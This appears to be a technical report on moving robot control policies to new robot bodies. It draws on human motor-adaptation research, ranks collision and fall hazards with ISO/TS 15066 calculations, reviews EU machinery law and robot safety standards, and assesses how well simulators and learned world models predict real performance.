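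The change in felt arm length may depend on the task. After 66 people used a tool to gather and sort objects at speed, they showed no sign of this change when judging distances between touches or locating the midpoint of the forearm. The slower reaching is therefore better established than the claim that tool use generally lengthens the brain's representation of the arm.

### Reaching against a force

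A grabber mainly changes the arm's geometry. For a change in dynamics, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, had eight people hold the handle of a small robot arm and make 10 cm movements to targets. The robot's motors pushed on the hand with a force that depended on its velocity $v$:

$$f = Bv, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -10.1 & -11.2 \\ -11.2 & 11.1 \end{pmatrix}\ \text{N·s/m}.$$

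A hand moving along the first axis at 0.3 m/s met about 3 newtons of resistance and a sideways push of about 3.4 newtons. At first, people's hands veered off course and hooked back toward the target. Their paths straightened over 1,000 movements, mostly in the first 500, until they looked much like ordinary reaches. By the end, some participants said they no longer felt the force.

On a few randomly chosen movements, the experimenters switched the force off without warning. The hand then veered in roughly a mirror image of the original error, and these after-effects grew with practice. If people had only stiffened their arms, their paths would have straightened without after-effects. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi concluded that people had learned to predict the force and push against it in advance.

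After-effects also appeared when people moved the arm to an area where they had never felt the force, so they hadn't just memorised what happened at each position. The experimenters then tested two versions of the force there. One pushed on the hand as before, while the other put the same torques on the shoulder and elbow, which pushed the hand in a very different direction at the new position. All eight people did better with the same torques, so they had learned the disturbance in terms of their joints. For one typical participant, the correlation between their paths and ordinary reaching paths was 0.91 with the same torques and 0.62 with the same hand forces.

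The same question arises for any correction a robot learns. If one joint is stiff, a correction expressed in joint angles should hold across the workspace, but a correction to the hand's position learned on the right side of the table could point the wrong way on the left. If the disturbance always pushes the hand in the same direction, as a hanging cable might, the hand-position correction should hold and the joint-angle correction could be wrong elsewhere. Engineers should therefore test a learned correction in a part of the workspace where none of its training data was collected.

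### How prediction drives correction and learning

Signals from the eyes and limbs reach the brain late, so a person who relied on them alone would move slowly. A forward model, like those engineers train for robots, predicts the result of a command so that the brain can act on that prediction before the signals arrive. In *Computational nature of human adaptive control during learning of reaching movements*, Bhushan and Shadmehr (1999) cite evidence that people holding a small object between finger and thumb adjust their grip in step with the load on it, which suggests that they predict the load from their own movements.

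The gap between prediction and sensation can serve two purposes. It can correct the brain's estimate of where the hand is during the movement. If $\hat x$ is the predicted position, $y$ the sensed one, and $K$ a number between 0 and 1 that expresses trust in the senses, a simple version is

$$\hat x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + K\,(y - \hat x).$$

If the prediction is 20 cm, the eyes report 22 cm and $K$ is 0.5, the new estimate is 21 cm.

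The same gap can also improve the next attempt. Suppose a disturbance pushes the hand sideways by $d$, the person already compensates by $b_n$, and each error adds a fraction $\eta$ of itself to the compensation:

$$e_n = d - b_n, \qquad b_{n+1} = b_n + \eta\,e_n, \qquad \text{so}\quad e_n = d\,(1-\eta)^n .$$

With a disturbance of 4 cm and $\eta = 0.2$, the first reach misses by 4 cm and the eleventh by 0.4 cm. If the disturbance disappears just before the eleventh reach, the same rule produces an after-effect, and the hand misses by 3.6 cm in the other direction.

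This account may be too simple. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, repeated the force experiment and found that the mirror image was absent or much weaker than such models predict. They suggest people learn to aim at a shifted target rather than learn new commands for reaching the old one. On either account, someone who has adapted should make errors when the force disappears, but the shape of those errors is less certain than the 1994 results implied.

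### Four lessons for robots

#### Errors are largest just after the change

People's first few reaches with a changed body are their worst. That is a reason to watch a robot's first movements closely, but not to expect later ones to improve. A policy with frozen weights and no memory doesn't learn from its misses, so if a wrong link length makes it reach 6 cm too far on the first attempt, it will tend to do the same on the hundredth.

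Some robots adapt, such as Liu and colleagues' walking robots and the arms that use Lee and colleagues' converter. For these robots, an average over many attempts hides the danger of the first few. In the example above, the mean error over 50 reaches would be 0.4 cm, a tenth of the error on the first reach. Engineers should report the first attempts separately and repeat them from a fresh start, because each run has only one first attempt.

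#### A body can work well while its owner misjudges its size

Cardinali and colleagues found that people grasped as accurately as before but located touches as if their arm had grown longer. People also often misjudge their own bodies without using a tool. *Distortion of mental body representations* (Longo, 2022) reviews evidence that healthy people misperceive distances on their skin, the position of their limbs and how their body looks.

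Safety margins partly explain why misjudging one's own width rarely causes trouble. In 1987 William Warren and Suzanne Whang found that people walking through a gap start to turn their shoulders when it is narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. Someone with 45 cm shoulders would turn for gaps narrower than about 58 cm. If they believed they were 10% narrower and kept the same ratio, they would walk straight through gaps as narrow as about 53 cm and still have 8 cm to spare.

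A robot can also succeed with a wrong self-model. If its policy outputs relative steps and its camera shows the gripper approaching the cup, the policy can use each new image to correct the last error. A forearm 6 cm longer than the description file lists may then hardly affect its grasping. But the collision software calculates the positions of the elbow and fingertips from the same wrong file, without correcting them from images, and may guide them into a shelf that the policy doesn't account for. A high success rate on an empty table therefore can't replace the self-prediction test.

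Conversely, a robot that fails that test by 1 cm may still be fit to drop towels into a basket if its collision margin is wider than the error.

#### Adaptation leaves errors when the old body returns

After-effects in people range from trivial to large. People who have just put down a grabber reach more slowly for at least 10 to 15 minutes, but they still grasp accurately. People who have adapted to reaching in a force field move their hand off course when the field disappears. Prism glasses, which shift the visual scene sideways, make the wearer miss a target to one side at first. The wearer learns to hit it, then misses to the other side after taking the glasses off.

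Robots can avoid this more completely than people, because engineers can save the old weights and calibration and restore them exactly. But engineers may not realise that the body has changed back. Suppose a converter has learned to command 25% more movement because a worn joint falls short. After a technician replaces the joint, the arm will overshoot until the converter adapts again or someone resets it. A repaired robot therefore needs the same checks as a damaged one. If the team has fine-tuned the weights for a new robot, it should also test them on the old one before using them there, since fine-tuning made the world models in *XEWorld* worse at predicting robots they had already been trained on.

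Errors after a repair can have causes other than an after-effect. In the experiments by Jo and colleagues, π0.5 often failed even after a locked joint came free. Because its weights had never changed, a more likely explanation is that the fault had left the arm and objects in positions the policy couldn't recover from. Restarting the task from its normal starting position distinguishes a leftover correction from a disturbed scene, because only the leftover correction would still cause errors.

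#### People slow down when predictions fail

The laboratory evidence for slowing down is weaker than for the other three lessons, although most people do slow down on an unlit staircase. The slower reaches after using a grabber are an example if Arbib is right, but not if people were moving as though they had longer arms. In the force field, people's hands moved faster on average after practice than they had in free space, so people don't always cope with a changed body by slowing down.

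Ordinary robot software has no equivalent. Most VLAs make no prediction that could fail, so they keep commanding movement at the usual speed, and the servo only pushes harder when a joint falls behind. If engineers want caution, they have to add it, for example by reducing speed as the self-prediction error $e$ grows:

$$v = v_{\max}\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{e}{e_{\text{stop}}}\right).$$

With $e_{\text{stop}}$ at 4 cm, a 1 cm error cuts the speed by a quarter, and a 4 cm error stops the arm.

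The way the software slows the arm also matters. In tests by Cui, Wang and colleagues, sending commands less often did far more harm than weakening them. This suggests making each step smaller while keeping the command rate the same, although a team would need to test its own policy in slow mode. Slowing down also can't fix an error in geometry. If the hand is 6 cm from where the software calculates it to be, it will still hit the table, though with less force.

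### One central model, many partial ones, or none

Hoffmann's 2020 comparison helps explain why people cope with such changes better than most robots. A conventional robot has one explicit model of its body, with true lengths and angles, that every part of its software uses. The brain has many partial models that overlap, serve particular tasks and combine several senses. These models are often inaccurate, but when one fails, another may still guide the movement.

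Hoffmann likens robots to Ian Waterman, who lost his sense of touch and his sense of where his limbs are, and has to rely on a conscious, mostly visual picture of his body. The comparison is imperfect because robots have joint sensors. But few have much sense of touch, and most can do almost nothing without their body model.

The central model has advantages when a policy moves to another robot. An engineer can check its link lengths with a ruler, and correcting one corrects every calculation that uses it. The model also works in postures the robot has never tried, whereas a learned model may only work near its training data. A VLA running through inverse kinematics combines an explicit model of the new arm with implicit knowledge of the old one in its weights.

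Another option is to do without a model wherever possible. In the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and a robot can sense it directly. Hoffmann extends this argument to the body, with the octopus as the main example. Its arms can bend almost anywhere, which would make inverse kinematics very difficult, and researchers have found no map of the body in its central brain. One hypothesis is that the octopus reaches without needing to know how long its arm is, by making a bend in the arm, aiming the base of the arm at the target, and sending the bend toward the tip until the suckers touch something.

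Robots can borrow part of this strategy. If the forearm is 6 cm too long, an instruction to move the gripper to a calculated height would drive the fingers into the table, but one to lower it slowly until it detects light contact can succeed. The second instruction requires a reliable contact sensor and a gripper that gives a little.

Direct use of the body has a serious drawback for transfer, though. Hoffmann acknowledges that the more a solution depends on one body's physical properties, the less likely it is to work on another. Policies that press on a table by aiming slightly below it already have this problem, because they rely on one arm's stiffness. Without a model, it is also harder to guarantee how the robot will behave. For transfer, it makes sense to keep an explicit model that engineers can correct, and to end a movement on contact where position is uncertain.

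### Where the comparison breaks down

The people in these experiments kept the same arm, eyes and brain, and only one thing was changed for an hour or so. Their brains had been learning about that body since before birth and kept learning during the test. A policy moved from a Franka to a YAM gets different links, motors, sensors and cameras all at once, and in most cases it has stopped learning. The speed at which people adapt is therefore no basis for estimating how quickly a robot will.

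Some people born without a limb still feel a phantom one, which suggests that the brain's model of the body is partly fixed from the start. Robots don't have this limit, because their software can load a description of a robot with three arms as easily as one with two.

The research also does not show that a robot should treat a new gripper like the old hand. *Against cortical reorganisation* describes brain scans of London litter-pickers, who use a gripping tool all day. Their brain responses to the tool and to hands differed more than those of novices, whereas they would be expected to differ less if practice merged the two. The scans measured responses to video clips, so they may not reflect how the brain controls the tool. But they fit the usual practice in robotics, where the software stores the tool's dimensions separately from the arm's, and an engineer can replace one without changing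 the other.

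## Deciding which failures are dangerous

A team can't decide from a success rate which faults to fix before people come near the robot. A robot that freezes in front of a cup scores zero but hurts nobody, while one that puts every cup on the shelf scores 100% even if its elbow sweeps through the space where a colleague is standing.

Counting collisions separately helps identify the dangerous failures. In the obstacle tests by Wang, Lv and colleagues described earlier, the steered arms succeeded in 64.2% of attempts and collided in 11.5%. At least 24% of attempts therefore failed without a collision, and a single failure count would not have distinguished these from the collisions.

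### Four questions about a failure

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury. The probability is hard to estimate for a policy on a new body, because nobody has a record of how the policy behaves on that body. Accident statistics don't provide that information either. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the national data available to a study of machinery accidents were inconsistent and gave little detail. Participants also wanted the study to establish whether the machine was at fault in each accident.

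An engineer can still rank failures with four questions:

- How much energy or force could reach a person?
- Would anyone notice in time to stop it?
- Can the damage be undone?
- Does the robot's own prediction of its movement reveal the fault?

The first three questions resemble criteria in the Machinery Regulation. When the Commission decides which kinds of machinery need stricter assessment, it must consider how severe and how reversible an injury would be, and whether people could avoid it. It must also consider how many people are exposed and how often, and a team should add these two questions for its own workplace. The fourth question matters because a robot that can detect a fault can stop itself sooner than a person can stop it.

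A person has little time to stop a failing robot. If they take half a second to see a problem and press the stop button, a robot hand moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 30 cm before the arm starts to brake.

### What a longer or heavier arm does in a collision

If a shoulder joint turns at 1 radian per second (about 57° per second), the hand of a straight 60 cm arm moves at 0.6 m/s. On an arm 1.3 times as long, the same joint speed moves the hand at 0.78 m/s. Kinetic energy is $\tfrac12 m v^2$, so with the same effective mass the impact energy rises by a factor of $1.3^2 = 1.69$. For an effective mass of 10 kg, it rises from 1.8 to 3.0 joules.

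The longer arm also needs more distance to stop. If the mass is concentrated at the hand and the brakes supply the same torque, stopping distance grows with the cube of the arm's length, so here it is 2.2 times as long. A hand that used to stop within 5 cm now needs 11 cm.

These figures apply to policies that output joint angles and to safety limits on joint speed. A policy that outputs hand positions moves the hand at about the same speed on either arm, although the elbow's speed may differ.

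Whether such a collision hurts depends on the person's body too. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that work beside people, treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. It assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing that spring:

$$\tfrac12\,\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_H\,m_R}{m_H + m_R}.$$

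Here $v$ is the highest permissible speed of the robot relative to the person, $F$ is the force limit, and $k$ is the stiffness of the body region. The reduced mass $\mu$ combines the effective masses of the body region, $m_H$, and the robot, $m_R$. As a rough rule, $m_R$ is the load the robot carries plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 18 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg object therefore has an effective mass of about 10 kg, and one with 34 kg and a 3 kg object about 20 kg.

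For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The force limit is 140 newtons for sustained pressing and twice that, 280 newtons, for a brief impact in which the person can recoil. A 10 kg robot gives $\mu = 8$ kg and a limit of

$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{8 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.63\ \text{m/s}.$$

For a 20 kg robot, $\mu = 13.3$ kg and the speed limit is 0.48 m/s. Doubling the robot's effective mass therefore lowers this limit by 23%, whatever the values of $F$ and $k$. The next table applies the model to the two arms at the same joint speed.

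| Arm length | Effective mass | Hand speed | Speed limit | Predicted peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 10 kg | 0.60 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 268 N |
| 0.78 m | 10 kg | 0.78 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 349 N |
| 0.78 m | 20 kg | 0.78 m/s | 0.48 m/s | 450 N |

The original arm was just within the limit. The longer, heavier arm exceeds it by about 60% with the same joint commands and would have to slow its joint to 0.62 radians per second to comply.

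The limits correspond roughly to the onset of pain, so exceeding them doesn't necessarily cause injury. The specification also limits pressure, so a collision below the force limits may still be unsafe. A narrow metal finger can exceed the pressure limit while the total force is acceptable, which means a new gripper with thinner fingers can make a collision worse at the same speed and mass. A blow to the face needs a separate calculation with much lower limits.

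### Seven failures in order of danger

The following order assumes a moderately strong robot working within reach of people. It is based on mechanics and judgement, not accident data, and could change for a different task.

| Failure | Energy or force | Would anyone notice in time? | Can it be undone? | Does self-prediction reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limits still set for the old body | Up to the most the new arm can deliver | No, until another fault occurs | Depends on that fault | No |
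| Fall of a legged robot | Very high | Often too late | Often not | Yes, once the fall begins |
| Wrong scaling | Grows with the square of the error | Only if the error is large | Depends on what is in the way | No |
| Misjudged reach or width | Same as in normal motion | Rarely before contact | Often | Yes, if a camera measures the hand |
| Dropped load | Weight times height | No | Depends on the load | Only after the grip slips |
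| Excess grip force | Low energy, high force | By the person it pinches | Rarely, for a crushed object | No, if it checks only position |
| Self-collision | Same as in normal motion | Usually, by the noise or a stalled arm | Usually, by repair | Yes, if the geometry is right |

**Safety limits left at their old values** come first because they remove the protection against the other failures. They do no harm until another fault occurs, so a robot can run for months without anyone noticing. The joint speed limit on the longer arm was one example. Another is a virtual wall, a boundary that software stops the fingertips from crossing. If the new gripper is 4 cm longer and nobody has updated its length in the software, the fingers can reach 4 cm past the wall without triggering an alarm.

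A wrong payload setting can interfere with contact detection. Many arms that work beside people detect contact by comparing each motor's torque with the torque expected from the arm's own weight. A gripper 1 kg heavier than the setting, held 80 cm from the shoulder, adds nearly 8 newton-metres at that joint, which looks like a steady 10-newton push on the hand. If an engineer raises the detection threshold to stop the false alarms, the arm becomes less sensitive to real contact.

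Falls involve far more energy than arm movements. If a 40 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 60 cm, the fall releases about 235 joules, roughly 150 times the energy that the chest model permits. Cutting the power, the usual remedy, makes matters worse because the motors keep the robot upright. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the hazard as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and a standing humanoid can't meet both requirements by switching off. This row of the ranking doesn't apply to robots bolted to a table.

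If the command rate stays the same, wrong scaling changes the arm's speed as well as the distance it moves. In the earlier example of wrong normalization statistics, each step was 2.5 times too long. At 15 steps per second, a hand meant to move at 18 cm per second would be commanded to move at 45. If it reached that speed, its kinetic energy would be 6.25 times as high as intended. Tai notes that safe handling of objects often depends on small margins near contact, such as the direction of approach and the moment the gripper closes. An error that is small compared with the arm's full range can still exceed these margins. Tai's replays involved no people, so they can't show how often the arm would hit someone.

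The danger of a misjudged reach depends on how much clearance the team allowed. The forearm in the earlier example is 6 cm too long, so the hand can strike something if the planned clearance is 5 cm, but has 4 cm to spare if it is 10 cm. Misjudged width is similarly dangerous when a mobile robot drives through a doorway where somebody is standing. These faults rank below wrong scaling because engineers can find them with the self-prediction test, but the ranking holds only if somebody runs it.

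A robot can drop a load even when the policy's commands are correct. Two fingers that each press with force $N$ can hold a mass of about $2\mu_f N/g$, where $\mu_f$ is the coefficient of friction. At the 2F-85's minimum grip force of 20 newtons, that is 2 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.5, but only 1 kg if smoother finger pads halve the friction. A 2 kg object that falls 1 metre lands in less than half a second with about 20 joules of kinetic energy. A dropped towel does no damage, so a team sorting laundry could rank this failure last, while a team whose robot carries hot drinks or glass would rank it higher.

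Raising the grip force to prevent drops can injure a hand caught between the fingers. The 2F-85's maximum of 235 newtons is well above the 140 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows for sustained pressure on a hand. Energy alone understates this hazard because the fingers move slowly and then keep pressing. The person can't pull away, which is why the limits for clamping are stricter than those for a brief impact. A policy that outputs only a gripper opening doesn't control grip force directly, so engineers have to set it in the new gripper's controller.

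Self-collision ranks last because it mostly damages the robot. It should rank higher if people can put their hands between the robot's two arms, or between its upper arm and forearm, because the closing links would trap a hand the way a gripper does.

### Why silent failures rank high

A fault that nobody notices has more chances to hurt someone. Suppose a wrong setting gives each attempt a 1 in 500 chance of striking a person's hand. If the operator spots the fault after one attempt, the total risk is 0.2%. If it goes unnoticed for $n$ attempts, the chance of at least one strike is

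$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^n,$$

or 63% after 500 attempts. A noisier fault could be 50 times as dangerous per attempt and still do less harm overall, as long as someone stops the robot the first time.

Silent faults also bypass safeguards that depend on a warning, such as the one suggested in the previous section, which slows the arm as its self-prediction error grows. If the policy's output is scaled wrongly on its way to becoming a command, the arm still goes exactly where the command sends it, so the error stays near zero and the arm keeps its full speed. The self-model misses the fault because the scaling happens before it makes its prediction. An independent limit on speed and force would still work, because it applies whether or not the command was intended.

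A fault can go unnoticed because the policy uses its camera images to correct for it. A team that sees 80% success may then collect more demonstrations, which could teach the policy to compensate for the wrong setting and to keep compensating after somebody fixes the setting.

For these reasons, silent faults are worth checking for before the arm moves near people, even if they seem unlikely. Most of the checks take minutes.

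### Safety counts that studies leave out

Most published experiments don't report how often policies on new bodies make dangerous movements. In their August 2026 survey, Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the kind of work that mainly remains when someone puts them on a new robot. The categories were connecting plans to skills, aligning controls, managing contact, and safe stopping and recovery. They put none of the 21 in the last category.

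No method had safety as its main stage, but this doesn't mean that the methods had solved safety. Domae and colleagues conclude that stopping safely and resuming after a failure has not yet become a central research target for these models. The sorting rule may also have kept the category empty. Each method could have only one main stage, and safety comes last, so a method that still struggled with controls or contact would normally be placed in an earlier stage. Three researchers sorted the methods independently, and all three agreed on the stage for only 10 of the 21 groups (κ = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Most of their disagreements were about the boundary between controls and contact, so they probably don't explain the empty category.

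In a second check, which is easier to interpret, Domae and colleagues searched the papers and public supplements for nine groups of methods, looking for counts of safety stops, human interventions and recoveries. They found none for seven groups, including well-known policies such as Octo, OpenVLA and π0. Their entries for the other two contain no counts either, and describe recovery as future work or as outside the model.

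Without those counts, a reader can't tell whether a policy with an 80% success rate froze in the other trials or reached 80% because someone kept pressing the stop button. The survey proposes a report card that includes the counts.

### Standards for arms and legged robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. Both parts have a 2025 edition. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 edition, and that the new standard has absorbed ISO/TS 15066. A team calculating contact limits should therefore take its values from the 2025 edition.

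Part 2 now explicitly covers the whole application, including the gripper, the object, the intended use and the safeguards. IDEC, which sells safety equipment, lists a new subclause on assessing the risk of contact between an operator and the application's moving parts. A team that fits a longer gripper has therefore changed something its risk assessment covered, even if the arm and the policy's weights are unchanged.

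Moving to a stronger arm can also bring stricter requirements. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 now divides robots into two classes and includes a test for the maximum force of Class I robots. The consultancy IBF Solutions describes Class I robots as very weak and posing no significant hazard. Their safety controls usually need only performance level b, the second lowest of five reliability grades. Nearly all other industrial robots belong to Class II and need more reliable controls. Testing a policy on a Class I arm does not show that it would be safe on a Class II arm with less protection than Class II requires.

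Neither part helps much with a robot in a home or shop. Part 2 excludes applications that the public can access (ISO, 2025).

Legged robots still lack a finished standard of their own. The engineering body IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active balancing. When ISO proposed a new standard, it explained that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines.

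The new standard, ISO 25785-1, had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The robots can have legs or wheels and any number of arms, but the standard applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover integrating the robots into applications. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of the work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.

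China may make some requirements mandatory. In December 2026 its industry ministry announced plans for compulsory national standards on humanoids, including mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua). The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is on whether to start these projects, so the requirements have not yet been set.

### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

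The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine legally becomes its manufacturer and must assess the risks, follow the required conformity procedure, and declare on their sole responsibility that the machine complies.

A substantial modification can be physical or digital, so new software can qualify as well as a new arm. A change is substantial only if the original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also need either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

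Replacing a policy on an arm inside a locked cage would probably not qualify, because the cage already protects people whatever the arm does. Fitting a heavier arm to a mobile base could qualify if the base then needs a counterweight. Installing a policy on a robot that works among people could also qualify if the team has to add a scanner to detect them and connect it to the safety controller.

Some dangerous changes may not count as substantial modifications. If a longer gripper makes the hand move too fast, an engineer may only need to lower a speed limit that the safety controller already has. Lowering the limit adds no guard or device and has nothing to do with stability, so on a plain reading the new gripper isn't a substantial modification. Yet the robot is unsafe until someone lowers the limit. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could clarify such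 cases, but the guide was still in draft in April 2026, and the Commission confirmed that it won't be binding. The legal test determines who is responsible, and a team shouldn't use it to decide whether a new risk assessment is worthwhile.

Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use don't become manufacturers. The Regulation also excludes machines specially designed and built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, but an ordinary commercial robot arm in a laboratory may not qualify.

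Other provisions of the European Union's text directly address failures in the ranking. Control systems must not let a held object fall, and machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. A machine must also record evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If this includes the policy's settings, the record would show a switch to the wrong normalization statistics, making that silent failure easier to investigate. Manufacturers asked for a delay to the provisions on protecting software from tampering and corruption, but in April the Commission foresaw no delay.

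If a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the Regulation requires an outside body to assess it. This might apply to a learned self-model that stops the arm before it hits someone, but the Regulation's definitions don't settle whether a network with frozen weights counts as self-evolving. A team may therefore find it simpler to keep a conventional speed and force limiter as the safeguard and use the self-model only as an additional warning.

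Since 27 July 2026, the technical duties for high-risk AI in machinery no longer come directly from the EU's AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists data governance, technical documentation and human oversight among the subjects they will cover.

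Two trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), objected to the wait in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published in *Social Europe*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why, and they argue that technical standards can't create protections missing from the law. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full, and manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. The general requirements already cover a robot that strikes someone, whatever software controls it. They are less specific about how a manufacturer should test a learned system or investigate its failures, which is where the delay matters most for policies moved to new bodies.

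## Testing in simulation and in learned world models

Before the policy moves a real YAM arm, engineers can run it on a simulated one, where a wrong setting can't damage the hardware. A physics simulator loads the arm's description file. At each step it calculates how the arm and the objects move, then renders the camera images that the policy receives next. A learned world model generates those images directly as video, without the physics calculation. Either way, the policy responds to the new images with new actions, and the cycle repeats.

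A physics simulator takes more work to set up than a learned world model, because someone has to supply every object's shape, mass and friction. A world model needs little more than a starting picture, but it must already have learned how the robot looks and moves.

### How closely simulated success matches real success

To check a simulator, researchers run several policies both in it and on a real robot. They usually report the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. They also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how costly the ranking mistakes are:

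$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. If three policies have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 20%, a simulator gets a score of 0.07 if it swaps the first two in its ranking and 0.33 if it swaps the last two. The second score is higher because someone who trusted that ranking could pick a far worse policy.

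*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MMRV and a simulator called SIMPLER, which puts photographs of the real background behind the simulated arm and adjusts the colours of objects to match. For six policies on Google's robot, the correlation averaged 0.92. Three of the six were the same policy at different stages of training, from barely trained to finished, and such a wide spread of ability makes a high correlation easier to get.

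SIMPLER has been less accurate for other policies. *AutoEval* (2025) found one that performed very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink, yet often succeeded on the real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent VLAs on nine tasks in three simulators. The average rank correlation with real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. REALM was also the only one that reproduced which changes hurt the policies most, and brief training on its images raised its correlation to 0.88. These differences are only suggestive, because a random ordering of five policies reaches a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

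SIMPLER's photographic backgrounds also require a fixed camera, so they suit few policies that use a wrist camera. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, instead reconstruct the whole scene in 3D from a short video, so the simulator can render any viewpoint. They first trained each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, the simulated results didn't rank the policies accurately, mainly because of small visual differences such as missing shadows. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, found a similar correlation between simulated and real results without extra training, using a Franka arm and a pair of YAM arms.

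Jain and colleagues also tried LIBERO, the benchmark used in many of the experiments on wrong settings and faulty joints. After training on it, nearly all their policies scored 90 to 95%, but their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. A high LIBERO score therefore helps little in choosing a policy for a real arm, though the benchmark can still show that a fault lowers performance.

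*SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on a real robot. The top two succeeded in 29 and 24 of 45 real attempts, a gap that chance could easily produce, so the agreement may be partly luck.

#### Policies inside generated video

In an early test, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that a world model preserved the ranking of policies. The model reproduced the arm's movements well but simulated objects less accurately.

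In the largest comparison with real trials, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data to generate four camera views at once. They ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in the simulator on five tabletop tasks, and people scored the resulting eight-second videos. The simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real ones.

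The team then edited the first frame to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that having to pick up an unfamiliar object would reduce performance the most and a nearby soft toy the least. The model was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly on them.

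*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.98 over six policies, but in an easier test. Its world model received the actions each policy had taken in the real attempt, so the policy never had to respond to a generated image. Those actions also contain clues about the outcome, since a robot that has dropped a cup may go back for it. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran its policies on generated images and reported a correlation of 0.88.

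| Study | Simulator | Policies | Robots | Trials | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Hsu and colleagues | Physics | 6 | Google's robot | About 1,500, including tests on a WidowX | r = 0.92 |
| Jain and colleagues | Physics | 4 | Franka | 20 real and 50 simulated per policy in each of 6 scenes | r = 0.90 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | Physics, three simulators | 5 | Franka | 1,115 real, 11,800 simulated | Rank correlation 0.40 to 0.70 |
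| Ranawaka and colleagues | Physics | 5 | Franka, two YAMs | 7 tasks | r = 0.91 |
| *SO-101 Bench* | Physics | 5 | SO-101 | 45 real per policy | Same ranking |
| Choromanski and colleagues | World model | 8 | ALOHA 2 | Over 1,600 real | Accurate ranking; r = 0.86 across scene changes for one policy |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | World model, recorded actions | 6 | Franka | 540 real | r = 0.98 |

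None of these studies set out to test a policy on a robot that the policy had not been trained on. A physics simulator is not trained, so it can at least load an unfamiliar arm, though Li, Hsu and colleagues tuned theirs with recordings from each robot. Veo's fine-tuning data included the ALOHA 2 robot. A world model that was not trained on the YAM arm may render it badly, as *XEWorld* found with its held-out robots, and the policy could then fail because its gripper has dissolved in the generated video.

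### Why a good ranking can come with wrong success rates

Ranawaka and colleagues tested three policies on one dish-stacking task. The policies succeeded 100%, 100% and 40% of the time on the real robot, but 34%, 64% and 0% of the time in simulation. The same policy did worst in both settings, and the correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.88, but average success was 80% on the real robot and 33% in simulation.

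This happens when the simulator makes the task harder for every policy, for example through slippery plates or odd lighting. If the simulated rate is

$$S = a + bR,$$

the correlation is exactly 1 for any $a$ and any positive $b$. Real rates of 90%, 60% and 30% could become 45%, 30% and 15% without affecting either measure.

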